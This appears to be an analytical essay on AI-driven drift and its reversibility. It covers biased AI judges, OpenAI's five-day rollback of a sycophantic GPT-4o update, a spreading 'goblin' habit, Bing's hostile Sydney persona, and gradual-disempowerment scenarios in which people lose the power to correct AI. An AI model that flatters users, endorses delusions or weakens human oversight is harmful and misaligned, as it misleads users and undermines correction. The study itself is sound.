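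Several of a company's instruments can depend on one source. Suppose a company trains an AI judge on its raters' labels and updates the judge every year. When the raters' catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the judge learns to overlook the same faults, and both show a fault rate of 8%. The company might take their agreement as confirmation. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which should help if the families have different biases, but would help less with a bias they all learned from the same web pages.

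Instruments are more independent when they measure something that AI text cannot easily affect. In the X-ray experiment, the researchers could count false reassurance because they had labels for what the original images showed. A hospital can compare AI reports with later scans, operations or deaths. Such evidence often comes late, and for some kinds of drift it doesn't exist. No laboratory test shows whether a summary is fair or an essay is original, so a company depends more on anchors to judge these qualities.

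Anchors work best if people set them up early. If the chatbot company set up its anchor only after its raters' catch rate had fallen to 40%, later ratings of the same answers would look steady. Experts could still find the faults that the raters miss, but only if AI text had not influenced the experts' standards too.

Even a good anchor gradually stops resembling current use. Suppose the company's anchor consists of short answers from 2023, while its chatbot now mostly writes long reports. The raters still catch 80% of the familiar faults, which occur in 6% of current outputs, but only 20% of a new kind of fault, which occurs in another 16%. They therefore flag 4.8% + 3.2% = 8% of outputs. Because the anchor contains only familiar faults, the company assumes the raters catch 80% of all faults and calculates that 10% of outputs are faulty, when 22% actually are.

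A frozen AI judge can become less accurate over time in a similar way. It has an advantage over people, because a company can keep an exact copy of it and be sure that its standards have not changed. But if it has always given higher scores to a certain style, and writers adopt that style, its scores will rise even if the writing is no better.

A company can renew an anchor gradually, for example by replacing a fifth of the items each year and having the same raters judge the outgoing and incoming items together. This connects each year's scale to the next, but small errors add up. If each connection has an independent error of about 2 points, a comparison across nine connections has an error of about 6. If the company also keeps the original items, it can make a direct comparison for the kinds of output that have not changed.

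An anchor also cannot show whether the old standard was right. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but that a radiologist should not start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because real tumours have become rare. If raters accept a phrase in 2026 that they rejected in 2022, they may have become careless, or the phrase may have become normal English. Rating the old answers again would show that their standard had moved, but people would still have to decide which standard to use.

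## Whether detected drift can still be reversed

Even if people detect a change and everyone agrees that it is harmful, they still need a way to undo it, which Premise 5 (reversibility) assumes they have. A developer can usually correct a model without outside help, by replacing or retraining it. Correcting the environment means repairing the texts, records, habits and skills that the model has already changed, which usually takes longer and depends on many other people.

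### How OpenAI withdrew an update in five days

The best evidence that drift can be corrected comes from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, then adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users also sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

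The updated model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for its models include a section against flattery.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

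Five days is a very fast response for a product of that size and supports the incremental argument. But the conditions were favourable. OpenAI still had the previous version and controlled every copy of the new one. Users also noticed the change quickly because they remembered what ChatGPT had been like a week earlier.

Slow drift would have been harder to undo. Suppose the share of flattering answers had risen evenly from 5% to 25% over ten updates instead of one. Restoring the previous version would remove only 2 of the 20 percentage points. To remove them all, OpenAI would have to go back ten versions and lose every improvement it had made since. Small steps, which are an advantage according to premise 1, make a rollback less useful.

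The rollback also did not help people who had already acted on bad advice. If one in 10,000 weekly users had made a serious decision because of that advice, that would be 50,000 people.

### What stays after the source is gone

A slower change at OpenAI shows that a habit can outlast its cause. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one a few months later.

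The reward signal for training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The other third appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting, because the habit had spread. OpenAI thinks that reusing models' outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training examples.

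In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, mentions of goblins became more common again, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. Goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a habit that can't be found by searching for a word, such as giving slightly overconfident medical advice, could spread in the same way.

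Published text is even harder to withdraw, because the developer doesn't control it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave like Sydney, including one that Meta released more than a year later. They consider the actual harm small.

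A model's effects on records and skills can also outlast it. If a bank withdraws a faulty risk model that led it to charge high interest rates, the defaults those rates helped to cause stay in borrowers' files. If the Polish endoscopists did lose skill after working with AI, they would at first find fewer adenomas without the system than they did before they started using it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

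David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that changing the car's design would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, other technologies had come to depend on the car.

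Perfect monitoring would not remove this dilemma. Suppose a group of hospitals introduces an AI system in one new department each month, and returning a department to its old way of working costs €50,000. The system causes a harm, such as a loss of skill, that appears only after two years of use, and the group detects it the day it appears. By then 24 departments use the system, so going back costs €1.2 million instead of €50,000. Better monitoring could not have helped, because it only shortens the delay between a harm and its discovery, and here the whole delay came before the harm appeared.

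Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. In practice this meant preferring small units to large ones, avoiding high fixed costs and keeping alternatives available. He agreed with the incremental argument that steps should be small, but he also wanted each one to be easy to reverse. In the hospital example, every step is small, but together they are hard to undo.

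Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of the harms. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge comes by degrees. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of the first cars. The effects of much AI are also more predictable than those of the first cars. A hospital can predict that follow-up care will change readmission rates before it installs a model, but it would have more trouble predicting how a chatbot will change its patients' habits.

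### Why going back is expensive

Dependence is one reason drift can be hard to reverse. In early 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's Claude in many systems, while the company insisted on limits to its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune (2026). An official had already conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses.

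Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users stalled and others prepared to return to Claude in case the dispute ended. The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

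A political dispute prompted this removal, not harmful drift, but it gives an idea of how long a reversal can take. Even with the president's backing, a deadline and substitutes, it took more than seven months. It also only replaced one AI system with others, and returning to work without AI would probably have taken longer.

People can also become attached to a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI (2026), some users had said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The withdrawal had taken six months, compared with five days for an earlier, unpopular update.

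Competition makes drift harder to reverse. If one company removes a popular but harmful feature, its rivals can take its customers. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI while distancing itself from Anthropic. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this risk, since no company would lose customers by obeying it.

Companies also increasingly use AI to repair AI. Codex helped OpenAI find the source of the goblins by comparing outputs that mentioned them with outputs that did not. People could easily check that result by counting words. Recognising a fault such as flattery takes judgement, and an AI system trained in a similar way to the faulty model might overlook it. A company that needs AI to diagnose its models also cannot easily switch off all its AI during the diagnosis.

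### How people could lose the power to correct

All these repairs depend on people having enough power to insist on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that power gradually, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system trying to seize control.

In their account, people keep institutions on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers, whose pay has long made up about 60% of the US economy and gives them money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out.

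AI could weaken each of these connections. If machines did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and less money would go to workers. Employers who expected this would train fewer people, which would make AI more necessary. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded mainly by oil. Attempts to fix these problems could also move them elsewhere. For example, if the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would become dependent on it just as it stopped needing them.

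Suppose people do all the work at a port, and their share then falls by 10 percentage points a year. They can close the port by striking as long as they do at least 30% of the work, so a strike would succeed in any of the first seven years but not in the eighth, even though their share falls by the same amount each year. Small steps don't protect them here because each one also reduces their ability to correct the drift.

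The early stages of drift may even be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers in such an economy would have little reason to object while they still had the most power to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons, and no one has measured the process as a whole. They go beyond their evidence when they state that the loss would be global and permanent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil revenue does not always make a government unaccountable. They expect competitors to displace anyone who resists AI, but laws can change what companies compete on, as laws against child labour did. They do say that people can still intervene, though they think limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps,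 because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it.

Later work makes a stronger claim but adds little evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, people delegate to AI, they lose their own abilities, and they are irreversibly disempowered. If each of the chain's five links had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 33% chance.

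### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual-disempowerment scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. According to Jedlička, these scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. Ishizaki and Sugiyama explicitly assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Kulveit and colleagues make no such statement, but they describe the risk as a natural continuation of current trends.

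Jedlička also objects that the scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, harm often provokes a response that reduces it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ, so the European Union might limit a use of AI that the United States allows.

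Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will become, possibly long before it does, and calls a large enough reaction a "social singularity". A widely believed warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but the evidence that resistance would succeed is weaker. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose that leverage. The charge that the scenarios treat people as passive is also too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and explain why AI-assisted policing might defeat them. Jedlička does not specify what conditions would let resistance change the outcome, and accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for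 a long time before unrest interrupts it. Unrest could also strengthen the existing order if a government suppressed it.

The protests over GPT-4o fit parts of both accounts. Users changed a large company's decision within days, so they had real power in 2025. But they used it to keep an AI model, which fits Jedlička's expectation that attachment to AI will create supporters as well as opponents. The two accounts differ largely on timing. In the port example, workers can still win if they organise in the fifth year, but not if they wait until the eighth. Neither paper estimates which stage society has reached.

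### Measures that keep correction possible

Keeping old versions of a model is the best-tested way to keep drift reversible. It let OpenAI undo its April 2025 update within about a day of deciding to. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can also keep using some older models for a limited time, which gives them time to adapt. But restoring an old version corrects only the model. If a hospital went back to an old model, its patients and staff would still have changed since that model was last used.

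Provenance records show which material came from which AI system, so people can find and remove it later. OpenAI had to filter its training data by searching for creature words, which works only for faults with an obvious vocabulary. Adding real data was the best remedy in the medical-records experiments by He and colleagues, but a hospital can do this only if it has labelled which records are real. The researchers did not test whether hospitals could keep those labels accurate for years. Google adds an invisible watermark to text from its Gemini models, which can help identify that text on the open web. Thorough rewriting can weaken the watermark, though, and it does not help with pages published without one.

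Staged adoption limits how much there is to reverse. If the hospital group introduced its system in one department every six months instead of every month, only four departments would be using it when the harm appeared, and going back would cost €200,000 instead of €1.2 million. However, other departments would wait longer for any benefit. Staged adoption has had mixed results so far. The staggered introduction of an AI colonoscopy device in US veterans' hospitals gave researchers a useful comparison group, but OpenAI's small user trial in April 2025 gave false reassurance because it measured whether people liked the model.

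People can also agree in advance on triggers, results that would oblige them to stop or go back. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers that automatically halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. OpenAI had no such rule for its expert testers' doubts in April 2025, so it could set them aside when the user trial went well. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI did not describe any release stopped by the new rule when it made that promise or in its later account of the goblins.

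Triggers are harder to apply when they depend on judgement than when they depend on a measurement, such as an agreed percentage fall in a share price. Anthropic's early-warning threshold depends on judgement, and METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed it. A company and its reviewers can disagree for months about whether a model has passed such a threshold, while more people come to depend on the model.
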